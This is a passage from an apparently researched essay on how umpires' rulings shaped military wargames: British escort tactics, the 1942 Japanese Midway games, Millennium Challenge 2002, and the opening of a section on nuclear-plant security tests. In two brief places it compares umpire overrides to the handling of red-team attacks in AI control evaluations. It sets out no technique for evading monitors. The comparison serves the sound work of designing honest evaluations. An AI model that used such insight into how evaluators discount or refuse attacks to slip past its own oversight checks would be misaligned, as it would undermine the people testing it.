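Carlson writes that German documents and the biographies of U-boat commanders contradict Roberts on the type of torpedo, on firing from inside the convoy and on diving afterwards. Lloyd and his co-authors disagree with Carlson about where the U-boats fired from. They write that the "aces", the small group of very successful captains, attacked at close range from inside the convoy, and that some of them then let it pass and came out behind. Strong names one of them, Otto Kretschmer, who recommended the method to others.

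The two findings may be compatible. The aces sank a great many ships, but as they were killed or captured, novices took over more of the U-boats, and many lacked the skill to get through the escorts. Roberts therefore probably identified a real tactic of the best captains and mistook it for the standard one. Strong reports that interrogations of captured U-boat crews confirmed many of Roberts's assumptions, but Roberts read the transcripts himself, after demonstrating his answer to Noble.

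In the unit's most famous game, in November 1942, Horton, who was taking over from Noble, played a U-boat captain against Okell to test another tactic, the Beta Search. She sank him five times out of five. Carlson believes that Roberts, as adjudicator, skewed the results, and notes that Horton's biography tells the story differently. Even Strong, who admires the unit, writes that Horton could not tell when an escort had spotted him and learned of each attack only when the staff told him it had begun. Real U-boat crews were very skilled at listening for escorts through underwater microphones. The fixed speeds and ranges did not prevent this disadvantage, because the adjudicator, Downes-Martin's "dominant player", also controlled what each side heard.

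### What the sinking figures can show

U-boats sank 120 merchant ships in October 1942, 76 in December and 31 in October 1943, but the fall was not steady. Sloan presents these figures as a downward trend that began as escorts put the unit's tactics into practice. Lloyd and his co-authors, however, put the peak of the U-boat packs' success in the winter of 1942–43, when escorts had been using Raspberry for more than six months. In twenty days of March 1943 the Allies lost over half a million tons of shipping, and nearly two thirds of the ships lost were in convoy.

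These losses do not show that the unit failed, either. From February 1942 the Germans used a new version of their Enigma cipher, which British codebreakers could not read for much of that year, while the Germans were reading British naval signals. More U-boats were also at sea. The U-boat campaign collapsed in May 1943, when the Allies sank 42 U-boats, but that is just as hard to attribute to one cause. By then the convoys had more escorts, better radar, small aircraft carriers and long-range aircraft. The Navy withdrew Raspberry that month and replaced it with a drill that put the visual search first again, so Raspberry can hardly have caused the lower losses of the following autumn. The monthly totals also include ships that sailed alone, which no escort tactic could have saved.

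A better test would compare escort groups with and without the unit's training under similar attacks. Patrick Blackett, the Navy's director of operational research, came close when he calculated that about 60 per cent of shipping losses were at least partly avoidable if the weaker groups could match the better ones. His figure shows how much good training might achieve, but not how much of that training the unit supplied.

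The evidence that the unit trained officers well is stronger than the evidence that it invented new tactics. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course between 1942 and 1945, and most escort captains were reservists with no formal education in fighting submarines. Peter Gretton, one of the most successful escort commanders, wrote that the game "made a number of very stupid officers really THINK". Carlson rejects much of what Roberts claimed to have invented but agrees that the training was extremely effective.

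## The Japanese games before Midway, 1942: an umpire overrules the dice

In the first days of May 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its next campaign in war games aboard the battleship *Yamato*. It planned to seize Midway, an American atoll in the central Pacific, and to sink the US aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. In the real battle a month later, Japan lost four carriers. War gamers still argue about the games because a senior umpire reportedly overturned a dice roll that had sunk two of those carriers in play.

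### A game with a deadline

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet, had championed the plan against doubts in the army and the naval general staff. According to Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a monograph from the US Army's staff college, the resistance collapsed after American carrier-launched bombers raided Japan on 18 April. The staff still had to hold a war game before the emperor approved the plan. The games ran from 1 to 4 May, and the emperor gave his approval on 5 May, which left no time for serious changes.

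The players came from the staffs that would carry out the operation, and in theory their job was to fight the battle on paper and find the plan's flaws. Each staff worked separately and sent its messages by runner, to imitate the difficulty of commanding scattered fleets. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, the carrier force commander, played himself, and a Japanese officer whose name is lost played the Americans. Umpires rolled dice under written rules to settle attacks, but the presiding umpire could change the result, so the adjudication was semi-rigid.

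The presiding umpire was Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, Yamamoto's chief of staff, so he was ruling on whether his own commander's plan worked. He was not especially attached to that plan. He had wanted to attack the British in India instead, but the navy dropped his idea after war games in February went badly, about ten weeks before he presided over the test of Yamamoto's plan.

Most players had barely had time to read the plan, and those with doubts kept them private. Nagumo disliked the plan, but Yamamoto had rebuked him for timidity after Pearl Harbor, and Nagumo said privately that he would rather die at Midway than be called a coward.

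### Nine hits, then three

During the game, American bombers from Midway attacked Nagumo's carriers while his own aircraft were away bombing the island. Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, one of the umpires, rolled the dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, which sank the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three. *Kaga* still sank, but *Akagi* got away with slight damage. Later even *Kaga*'s loss lapsed, and the ship sailed again in the next part of the games, the invasion of New Caledonia and Fiji. (Hanson has *Akagi* returning instead, but in his own account *Akagi* never sank, so this looks like a slip.)

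The episode is known from one book, Fuchida and Okumiya's *Midway, the battle that doomed Japan* (1955). Mitsuo Fuchida led *Akagi*'s air group and attended all four days of the games. Later accounts add no second witness. *Shattered Sword* (2005), by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, overturned much of the accepted history of the battle, but it cites Fuchida and Okumiya for the ruling. Hanson cites both books and uses Ugaki's diary for other points, but not for this one. If anyone kept a record of the games, it did not survive the war.

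Fuchida's account is not reliable enough to use alone. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) lists some of his errors. He wrote that the Japanese strike aircraft were minutes from take-off when the American dive-bombers arrived, but official records show that they were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender. He wrote his book for Japanese readers who had turned against their wartime leaders, and it treats Ugaki harshly.

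The museum calls Fuchida the only eyewitness, but his co-author, Okumiya, was there too and rolled the dice. Okumiya's part in the book makes outright invention less likely, though he may have been biased, since he was the umpire whom Ugaki overruled. Fuchida and Okumiya also credit Ugaki with a sensible warning later in the games, which they could have left out if they only wanted to make him look bad. Ugaki probably did reduce the damage from a bombing attack, but the exact numbers are less certain.

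### Was the override wrong?

Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) questions the usual reading of this story, in which a biased senior officer overruled dice rolls that pointed to a disaster and the fleet then sailed into it. Perla pointed out that B-17 bombers attacked the Japanese force more than once in the real battle and never hit a ship (passage reproduced in *Japanese Midway Wargame*, Galarneau 1991, a post to an online military discussion group). The Naval War College Museum also argues that, although the B-17s dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs at the carriers, bombers flying level at high altitude could not hit a warship manoeuvring at speed. Ugaki's three hits were therefore closer to the real result of zero than the original nine.

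This defence relies on evidence from June, which Ugaki did not have in May. He may have had other grounds. After the war, an officer who had served with the carriers told American interrogators that dive-bombing was the attack they feared most (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Battle of Midway interrogation of Japanese officials*). If that was the common view in the fleet, Ugaki could reasonably have thought nine hits by level bombers absurd. But nobody recorded him giving a reason, and Fuchida and Okumiya call the reduction arbitrary.

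We also can't tell whether nine hits was a freak result, as the museum suggests, because the game's bombing rules are lost. The museum writes that the umpire rolled a pair of dice. If he added them to get the number of hits, he would have got nine or more in 10 of the 36 possible rolls, and never fewer than two. In that case the rule was at fault, and the remedy was to write a better one and apply it to Japanese level bombers as well, because changing one result for one side would leave the rule just as wrong for the next attack.

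Fuchida and Okumiya also make a broader charge, which is more damaging than the one about the nine hits. They write that Ugaki often overruled the umpires, and that every operation, up to and including the assault on Hawaii, succeeded "without the slightest difficulty". An umpire who was only correcting bad rules would sometimes have to rule against his own side. Fuchida and Okumiya are again the only source, though Parshall and Tully also think little of the games, calling them "four days of scripted silliness".

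The staff had another invasion to rehearse and may have brought *Kaga* back simply to have the whole fleet for it. The umpires of the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 similarly refloated ships so that the training could continue. Hanson accepts that umpires may sometimes do this, provided they record what they changed and why.

In the real battle, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 006*, attacks by Midway's aircraft and the American carriers' torpedo bombers kept the Japanese from getting their own strike ready on deck, which saved the American carriers from severe losses. If the game scored bombers only by their hits, its scoring would have left out this effect whether the umpire recorded nine hits, three or none.

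The carriers were also less tough than Ugaki's ruling might suggest. On 8 May, four days after the games ended, three American bombs in the Battle of the Coral Sea put the carrier *Shokaku* out of action for at least three months. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (USSBS) counted three hits by carrier dive-bombers on *Soryu* at Midway, two on *Akagi* and four on *Kaga*. The total of nine matches Okumiya's dice by coincidence, but it suggests that the game had overrated the bombers rather than the damage that nine bombs could do.

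### The carriers on the flank

The games produced a second disputed ruling, which gets less attention. Hanson takes the account from Parshall and Tully and from an essay by Masataka Chihaya, a former Japanese naval officer. The American player brought his carriers up much earlier than the planners expected and struck Nagumo's exposed flank, badly damaging the Japanese carriers. An umpire declared the move "impossible", put the American carriers somewhere else and replayed the turn. The player pleaded in tears, but the umpire would not reconsider. In June the real American carriers attacked at about the same time and from about the same place as in the game.

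Retellings tend to blend the two rulings. In the message that Galarneau was answering, American carriers sank two Japanese carriers, and the referees refloated them after a protest. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* leaves out the bombers and the dice.

In the passage that Perla quotes, Fuchida and Okumiya describe a discussion and do not mention a forbidden move. Some of those present criticised Nagumo's force for operating recklessly. Someone asked what the force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its aircraft were attacking Midway, and Ugaki himself urged the players to take the possibility more seriously. In Hanson's version, Yamamoto asked the question at the end of the games. Commander Minoru Genda, Nagumo's air officer, replied with a motto that loosely means "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto found this inadequate, criticised Nagumo for having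 no plan, and told him to keep half of his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes.

These accounts could all be true of different moments. The umpire barred the attack in the game, Genda dismissed the possibility in discussion, and Yamamoto took it seriously enough to give an order. But the order was only verbal, the staff did not change the plan, and Nagumo's force did not follow the order in the battle. Hanson reports that some historians think this failure may have contributed more to the defeat than anything else. If they are right, the umpire did not hide the danger from the senior commanders, because Yamamoto had spoken of it.

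Neither Hanson nor the accounts he cites explain why the umpire thought the move impossible, but the plan suggests a possible reason. The planners assumed that the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor, that it would sail only after the attack on Midway had begun, and that it would then need three days to arrive. On those assumptions, American carriers could not have been on Nagumo's flank so early. The sailing time was a physical limit, like the torpedo range in the Liverpool games, but the departure date was a guess about the enemy's behaviour. If the umpire relied on these assumptions, he treated that guess as equally fixed. The Americans had decoded Japanese radio messages and sailed early. The player could make his move without guessing this, since he only had to suppose that the carriers might already be at sea.

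### A changed number and a missing battle

Perla concluded that the Japanese went wrong at Midway by ignoring the questions that play had raised, not by changing a few dice rolls. The two rulings mostly support this. Ugaki changed the number of hits after others in the room had heard it, so people can still argue about whether it should have been nine, three or zero. His override also did not conceal the threat from Midway's aircraft, since the carrier force expected them to attack. If the nine hits had stood, the navy might have wrongly learned to fear high-altitude bombers.

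When the umpire moved the American carriers, he removed a battle from the game. The players never found out whether their scouts would have spotted the carriers in time, how quickly Nagumo could have launched a strike, or whether half of his level bombers would have been enough. Yamamoto's order was meant to deal with this threat, but the game had not tested it. In an AI control evaluation, overruling the dice would be like marking down the damage from one attack, while moving the carriers would be like telling the red team that its attack could not happen and asking for another. An auditor can check the reduced damage against the original score, but somebody would have to run the rejected attack to check whether it could have happened.

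Perla may still be too lenient about the override. Players who see the presiding officer repeatedly set aside rulings have less reason to raise objections, and most players in the Midway games were already keeping quiet.

Some warnings failed for reasons unrelated to the umpires or the dice. Rear Admiral Kusaka, Nagumo's chief of staff, worried that the carriers' radios might not pick up enemy signals. Players proposed two ways of stationing *Yamato* to relay them, and Yamamoto rejected both. During the approach to Midway, he received intelligence that American carriers might be on their way, assumed that Nagumo had heard it too, and kept radio silence. Parshall and Tully dispute the technical part of this story, because they think the carriers' radios could receive the messages perfectly well.

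The same navy had responded much better to a bad result eight months earlier. In September 1941 it gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor, with Captain Kanji Ogawa, an intelligence officer who had watched American defence exercises there, commanding the American side. His patrols found the Japanese force, and he disrupted both waves of the attack and sank two carriers. The staff let the result stand and changed the plan so that the carriers would come from the north and make their final run at high speed by night. When the staff played the new plan, it worked. So neither naval culture nor umpires' loyalty to their commanders can fully explain what happened in May. In September the navy still wanted to know whether the attack was feasible, and it had almost three months left to change the plan.

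The navy had one more chance to reconsider Midway on 25 May, when many of the same officers met aboard *Yamato* for another game. Hanson thinks this one may have been closer to a rehearsal. The admiral who had commanded at the Coral Sea reported on his losses there. *Shokaku* was under repair and its sister ship *Zuikaku* had lost too many aircraft to fight, so Nagumo would have four carriers instead of the six in the original plan. There is no sign that anyone raised the question of his flank again.

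## Millennium Challenge 2002: how rules and rulings removed the attacker's strategy

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American war game that ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, and its umpires intervened far more than Ugaki had before Midway. They put most of a sunken American fleet back into play, refused several of Red's planned attacks, and eventually wrote Red's moves themselves. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine Corps lieutenant general who commanded Red, listed these interventions in a secret report dated 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). For most of the constraints on Red, the report gives the control cell's reason and Van Riper's estimate of the damage to the test. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years and a review by five agencies to release part of it.

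### Two purposes for one exercise

The US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the four services to fight together, spent two years and $250 million on the exercise, which Congress had required. About 13,500 people took part, at nine live-force sites and 17 simulation sites. Live forces made up about a fifth of the total, according to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The imaginary war took place in the Persian Gulf in 2007. The staff ran it by linking 42 computer models that the services had designed for their own use.

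The command wanted to know whether American forces could carry out "rapid decisive operations", which meant winning in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. The method had two main parts. Effects-based operations would use diplomacy, money and information as well as weapons to change what the enemy's leaders wanted or could do. An operational net assessment, a large store of analysis about the enemy's politics, economy and forces, would help the staff predict the results of each action. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, gives the hypothesis that a headquarters with both could conduct rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy of 2007.

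Myers, an analyst at the command, wrote that its mission was to demonstrate this ability as well as to recommend changes. In the exercise directive, which Van Riper quotes, the purpose was likewise to "demonstrate and assess" the concept. These aims conflict because a demonstration has to reach its planned end, while a test may show on the fourth day that the concept does not work. The command's analysis plan defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which did not include rejecting it. However, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, General William Kernan, the head of the command, said beforehand that he expected some of the things under test to fail but most of them to work.

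The live forces made it harder to let events in the simulated war decide what happened next. In a Pentagon briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan said he had about 17 days for the whole exercise and large transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise landings on a fixed date, whatever had happened in the simulation.

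The control cell had to reconcile the two. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes a cell under Gary Luck, a retired army general, that managed the exercise, assessed the effects of moves and told each side what had happened. Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and Red had 90. Computer models calculated the results of attacks and the control cell could change those results, so the adjudication was semi-rigid. The cell could also refuse a move before it reached the models. It had to keep play fair, but it also had to make sure that every concept was tried in the time available, which gave it a reason to prevent an attack from ending the war early.

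The umpires were not independent of the concepts either. Gary Anderson, who was on a red team for the exercise, and Dave Dilegge write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's concept developers oversaw Red, Blue and the control cell, and later ran the analysis. Van Riper had already seen what this could lead to in the command's exercise the previous year, when the control cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue had never found them, but the staff assumed that future sensors would. The command then told Congress that the exercise supported its ideas. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next exercise would be "free play".

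### Ambiguity, denial of access and asymmetry

Van Riper played a major general who controlled the south of a Gulf state and a group of disputed islands. He did not expect to match American forces in open battle, so his strategy relied on three other approaches.

The first was ambiguity. Red would conceal whether the general was obeying his government or defying it. Terrorist groups, pirates and a fishing company would pursue their own aims, and Blue would struggle to tell who was directing whom. Destroying the general's army might then not stop the attacks, and Blue would have no clear excuse to strike him for what the others did.

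Red also planned to keep Blue out of the region by laying mines, attacking the ships and aircraft bringing Blue's forces, and threatening neighbouring governments that lent Blue their bases. If the fleet still reached the Gulf, Red would strike it from land, sea and air together. Red would use its air defences against the paratroopers, and chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland.

The third approach was asymmetry, which meant using weapons and methods that Blue could not or would not use in return. Van Riper considered the chemical weapons the most important of these. He also had terrorists, small boats, miniature submarines and captured freighters.

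The three approaches depended on one another. The terrorists helped with all of them, and the chemical weapons were both the last barrier to an invasion and the main asymmetric threat. So if the control cell removed either the terrorists or the chemical weapons, it would weaken much more of the strategy than one would guess from counting the forbidden weapons.

### How many ships did Red sink?

Blue sent the general a list of eight demands, with a deadline of 27 July. He had twice tried and failed to open talks, and a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf that morning. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he attacked first. According to Zenko, Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide attacks. Nineteen ships, including the only aircraft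 carrier, sank in about ten minutes.

Missiles did most of the damage. Van Riper wrote that his small boats and other minor unconventional weapons had "minimal effects", although the speedboats feature in most retellings.

To rule on this damage, the models first calculated the number and type of missile hits on each ship, and a retired naval officer then judged what those hits would have done. He had 30 years' experience of surface warfare and had commanded a unit that trains sailors in damage control and firefighting. His list separated destroyed ships from ships out of action, so "sunk" may be too strong a word for some of the nineteen.

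The control cell then issued its own list, in which only four ships were destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It recorded many of the ships on the expert's list as fully operational. The expert had judged the *Cleveland*, an amphibious transport, to be out of action, but the control cell listed it as still sailing at 15 knots.

Somebody later found an error that had favoured Red. A fault in how the models were linked had prevented one type of Blue missile from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which was generous to Blue because real defences would probably have missed some. This saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. If his total before the correction was nineteen, the error explains one ship of the fifteen-ship difference between his count and the control cell's.

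Two other problems, which the expert's correction did not address, may explain more. Kernan told reporters that the live amphibious ships had to stay in approved training lanes, and that the models moved the simulated ships to match. The fleet therefore sat within sight of Red's coast, although the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The ships' automatic defences had also started firing at simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the staff turned the defences off.

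Nobody can say how many ships Red would have sunk in a better simulation. The defences were unrealistic in both settings, because a real crew in crowded waters would neither shoot at every airliner nor stop defending itself. A useful check would have been to move the fleet back out to sea, give the defences a reasonable chance of telling friend from foe, and run the attack again.

According to Van Riper, the control cell instead based its count of four on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (Blue's joint task force). It started from the fleet that Blue needed for the next event and worked back to the losses. Such a ruling depended on the training timetable, so better data about missiles or damage control could not have changed it.

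Van Riper added that the gap between the models' results and the control cell's rulings lasted throughout the exercise and affected land and air forces too. Some of the models' errors also favoured Blue. Blue fired 117 missiles in total at Red's ballistic missiles. One of the two types it used could not hit such targets, because the Pentagon had cancelled the version that could. The first 50 of the other type were not due until 2008. Even if those 50 had arrived a year early, Blue would have fired 67 more missiles than it had. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw any conclusion from Blue's success at missile defence.

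Accounts differ on what happened to the sunken ships. Zenko writes that Kernan told the control cell to refloat them, while Jones, who used Van Riper's report, writes that four stayed sunk. Anderson and Dilegge say that the control cell restored Blue's force several times and took away more of Red's capabilities each time, until Blue could compete with Red. According to the newspaper Dawn, officers in 2002 would not say whether play had restarted.

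### What the control cell refused

Van Riper rated each constraint by how much it would affect a fair assessment of the concepts. The table lists the main constraints, except the ruling on the fleet.

| Constraint | Reason the control cell gave | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blue moved its forces to the Gulf before play began, and Red could not interfere | Blue could not revise its plan of operations in the interval | Moderate |
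| Red could start no major attack between 21:00 and 09:00 | Too few Blue staff to play around the clock | Significant |
| The control cell kept changing the night rules (by his count, three times in three days) | None recorded | Minimal, but nobody should use the night results |
| Red could not pursue its ambiguity strategy freely on the first two days | Blue's players from civilian agencies had other work | Significant |
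| Terrorists could not shoot down a transport or a tanker aircraft | A computer handling Blue's deployment had too little memory to change the schedule | Moderate to significant |
| Red could not use chemical weapons | Out of character for the general; later, a secrecy rule | Significant |
| The exercise director took over Red's decisions from 29 July | Simulated forces had to match the live landings | Very significant |
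| Red's troops on two of four islands surrendered by script | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate, but very significant with the other scripting |
| The control cell scripted the Red commander's location from 5 to 9 August | Blue's sensors could not find him | Very significant |

Van Riper had a grievance, and he calls these ratings subjective himself. But he did not rate every problem as severe, and thought, for example, that the simulated news coverage had only a minor effect. He also quotes the control cell's messages, with dates and times. He is less reliable on what Blue was doing, because he could see little of it. He complained that Blue had made almost no attempt at propaganda, then learned after the exercise that Blue had run many such operations but the products had never reached his team.

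The control cell imposed several of the restrictions on Red to make up for shortages in the exercise. Red could not fight at night because Blue lacked staff, could not confuse Blue's diplomats because the people playing them were busy, and could not attack transport aircraft because a computer was full. The real United States would have had night crews and diplomats, so these shortages were not evidence of whether Red's attacks would work.

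The night rules also went further than the shortage required. They could have stopped all fighting at 21:00, but the 29 July version let Blue's ground forces start a fight while barring Red's from doing so. In a passage of its final report that Zenko quotes, the command accepted that the changes caused confusion and may have given Blue an advantage.

The protected deployment mattered because the concept was supposed to be rapid. For the 17 days before play began, Blue's ships, aircraft and advance troops moved into position, while the control cell forbade Red to use mines or launch missile attacks from disguised merchant ships. Organisers usually have to choose a starting position, but this one meant that Blue had to show only that it could win once its forces had arrived. Much of Red's strategy was meant to stop them from arriving.

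The refusal to let Red use chemical weapons is harder to judge because officials gave three different reasons for it. On 29 July, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director replied that this did not fit the general's "persona". On 1 August the officer then acting as Red's commander asked again, and the control cell said that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. After the exercise, officials gave a practical reason. General Peter Pace said in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002) that Red had wanted to attack a live unit, and that stopping the unit would have spoiled an expensive event. Kernan said that real commanders would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed elsewhere, but he had neither the time nor another training area.

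The practical reason justified sending the troops in on schedule, but it has no bearing on whether a real enemy would use sarin. An honest record would therefore have listed Blue's landing as untested against chemical weapons. The first reason was that the attack was unrealistic, and an analyst who accepts that would see no gap in the test to record. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, still defended that reason in September. Van Riper had already disputed it in his August report, writing that, according to the command's own profile, the enemy general would use chemical weapons if Blue's ground forces attacked the mainland.

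There is a reasonable case for giving Red a character when an exercise tests how the general responds to pressure. Effects-based operations are meant to influence a particular leader, so Blue cannot test them on an opponent who ignores every threat and bribe because he is playing to win. This reasoning does not extend to testing whether Blue's forces could survive an attack that the general was able to make.

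### Attacks that the models missed and attacks that nobody judged

Red could also lose an attack because of gaps in the models, even if no one refused it. The models included much of Red's infrastructure but not that of Blue or of neutral countries, so the staff assessed Red's attacks on those targets by hand and in less detail. Van Riper thought this made little difference. The models also did not properly represent a laser device meant to protect Red's best air-defence missiles from guided bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002) reports "major success" for the imaginary force of stealth aircraft that the air force sent against advanced air defences. Some of that success may have come from the flawed modelling of the laser device.

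The exercise's treatment of Red's communications was a more serious mistake. Van Riper knew Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so he gave his subordinates broad orders that they could follow without further instructions, sent the most sensitive messages by courier, and had control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights. Red used its electronic systems mainly for urgent or routine messages.

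The control cell's intelligence staff used a model called DICE (Distributed Information Warfare Constructive Environment) to work out what Blue's strikes on this network achieved. They assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain parts of the network, Red would automatically switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Blue would then gain intelligence from its strikes that Red's use of couriers should have prevented it from getting.

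The Liverpool rules kept physical limits separate from players' choices, but here the staff mixed the two. Whether a bomb destroys a relay station is a physical question, but what the enemy does next is a choice, and Red had already made it. Blue's operational net assessment even included this information. The control cell needed detailed briefings before it accepted that Red would not communicate as Americans would. A fair model would also have slowed Red's messages to reflect its use of couriers, as Reisswitz's umpires did when they delayed dispatches.

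The control cell also allowed most of the terrorist attacks, and even counted some as successes, but never worked out what they had done to Blue. Nine succeeded against targets in Blue's own area of operations, and Van Riper saw no response except a raid on one man. An attack on a supply base should reduce the defender's fuel, or force it to use troops to guard the next base. These attacks had no such effect, and Blue carried on at the same speed. The control cell also held back attacks on Blue's supply routes until Blue had enough forces in place for the effect to be manageable.

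These omissions are harder to find afterwards than the override of the ship losses, which left two damage lists that anyone can compare. A refused attack at least leaves a request and an answer. The terrorist attacks left only a record of Blue's success, which a reader might take to mean that Blue had withstood them.

### The control cell takes over Red

By 29 July the live landings were close and Red's air defences were still in the way. The exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, began giving orders directly to Red's chief of staff. According to the *Army Times* article reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), the chief of staff was a civilian employee of the command, and Smith was his boss outside the exercise. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stepped down as commander. Pace told reporters that Van Riper had not resigned, which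 is true in the sense that Van Riper stayed to the end as an adviser.

Van Riper reproduces some of the messages that followed. One lists each of Red's air defence systems and notes which radars are switched on, so that Blue could find and destroy them. If Blue's strikes failed to clear a path, the staff would turn off the remaining systems. In another, the control cell says it is "aligning numbers on the objectives" so that each side has the right strength for the coming battles. Zenko adds that Red could not fire at the V-22 aircraft carrying the marines or at Blue's C-130 transport planes.

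From then on, Van Riper wrote, the staff designed most encounters to produce the result they wanted. Blue's commander decided to hunt down the Red general, but Blue's sensors could not find him in the simulation. From 5 August the control cell gave Blue the general's location every day, until Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August, as scheduled.

An earlier raid on a terrorist group shows how a scripted event could become evidence for the concept. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander praised the raid as a sign that the operational net assessment worked, because the assessment had let him use a small force instead of a large one. According to Van Riper, special operations staff in the control cell had given Blue the intelligence directly, not through the assessment, and the staff later reworked the operation so that the intelligence appeared to come from the database. In September,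 Cash told reporters about what was apparently the same operation, saying that a commander had chosen a small raid over a conventional attack because of the net assessment.

### The command's defence

Kernan mainly argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. In an exercise, two sides fight and the better one wins, whereas the organisers of an experiment set up the conditions they want to study, even if that means interfering with one side. Kernan said that Van Riper had concentrated on Red and did not know about many of the practical limits, but that much of his criticism was valid from that narrower position. Pace similarly said that "somebody has to be the object of the other person's experiment."

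The argument works for some of the things the command wanted to learn. Late in the exercise, the staff forced Blue's commander to plan a risky raid at short notice. Kernan said they mainly wanted to see how quickly he could gather intelligence, make a decision and pass it to his units, rather than whether he would win. A scripted enemy can be good enough for that, just as a fire drill tests an evacuation without a fire. Van Riper accepted that he could not assess the procedures and technical tools being tested, and that the exercise may have helped to improve them.

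The argument does not work for the central hypothesis, which was about beating a determined enemy. An experimenter controls the conditions so that the result can vary, but here the control cell also fixed the result. Kernan had also told reporters before the exercise that it was free play and that Red could win. In September he said he wished he had not used the phrase "free play".

The command did learn something from losing the fleet. Cash said that the operational net assessment was meant to let Blue "see all, know all" and had "obviously" failed. He had known that Red was about to attack and had watched Blue's staff miss the signs, although their commander suspected an attack. Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts for approval and sent the other two, effects-based operations and the net assessment, back for more work. Zenko writes that officials claimed to have validated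 every major concept. Kernan did not say that at this briefing, though other officials may have said it.

The control cell's rulings did not always decide what the command learned. In one case, the analysts drew a lesson that contradicted the ruling. On 5 August, Blue bombed a store of chemical weapons, and the control cell ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and hurt nobody. In September, Kernan and Cash described what seems to be the same strike as a serious mistake that would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians.

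Its published accounts were less frank. Myers called the exercise a success and did not mention the loss of the fleet. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* opens by calling the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Later in the 752-page report, as Zenko found, the command conceded that the staff had restricted Red's play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this had ensured Blue's victory. According to Jones, the command rated the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful". The public could not read the report until about a decade later.

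Zenko thinks the trouble was inevitable because Congress wanted live troops and simulations together, the lines of authority were unclear, and the Pentagon's leaders were determined to see the new concepts validated. Van Riper thought the concepts were dangerous, expected the military to use them in Iraq, and set out to show their faults by winning outright. Zenko's account makes the control cell's decisions easier to understand, because Luck and Kernan had thousands of people waiting and no authority to drop any of the exercise's aims. But a test needs an attacker who is trying to win, and Van Riper's motives had no bearing on whether his attack worked under the rules, so they count less against the exercise than the command's motives do.

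### Which constraints made sense for training?

Refloating the fleet was justified as training, because the paratroopers and marines would have gained nothing from going home after ships were sunk in a simulation. To make the exercise useful as a test too, the command could have kept the first battle as a result, corrected the models' errors, and treated everything after the restart as a separate trial. Anderson and Dilegge say that the control cell promised Red that the analysis would include the earlier runs, and then broke the promise. Their criticism seems too harsh for the first battle, since the final report describes how Red surprised Blue, but it may be true of the later ones.

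The same solution would have worked for the landings. Live troops can jump from a real aircraft while a model records that Red has shot it down. The control cell could have left Red's air defences on, let the simulated missiles fire, recorded the losses, and given Blue replacements for the next stage. Blue's commander would still have practised the landing, and the analysts would have had an estimate of the losses. For chemical weapons, the troops could have landed on time while the staff simulated the sarin attack separately. Kernan himself said he would prefer to test most concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and try again.

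An AI developer faces a similar choice when a red team's attack brings down a system that the rest of a control evaluation depends on. The organisers can restore the system and carry on, as long as they still count the attack in the results.

The limits on night fighting made sense for both purposes, because people have to sleep. They made the test's night results unusable, but the other results were unaffected as long as nobody relied on the night results and both sides had the same limits. The protected deployment was also acceptable if the command limited its claim to forces that had already arrived. The surrender of two islands let Blue's staff practise attacking the other two, but it also hid the finding that Blue did not have the strength to take the four islands it had planned to take. Van Riper saw three possible explanations: the designers had made Red too strong, Blue's assessment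 had failed to direct its forces well, or the models had left Red with too many survivors. The command could have investigated which was right, but the script made that unnecessary.

Scripting the location of Red's commander is the hardest intervention to defend as part of a test. It gave Blue's special forces a target they needed for practice. But the operational net assessment was supposed to help Blue understand the enemy well enough to strike at the people who mattered, and for several days Blue could not find the most important one. That failure was a poor result for the concept, and the control cell overrode it by giving Blue the commander's location.

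## Mock attacks on US nuclear plants: testing against a written description of the attacker

In Millennium Challenge, the control cell decided during play what Red could do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, defines the attacker's capabilities in advance in a written description called the design basis threat. Plant owners must design their defences to stop that attacker. About every three years, a mock force with the same capabilities attacks each plant in a force-on-force exercise.

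### The attacker on paper

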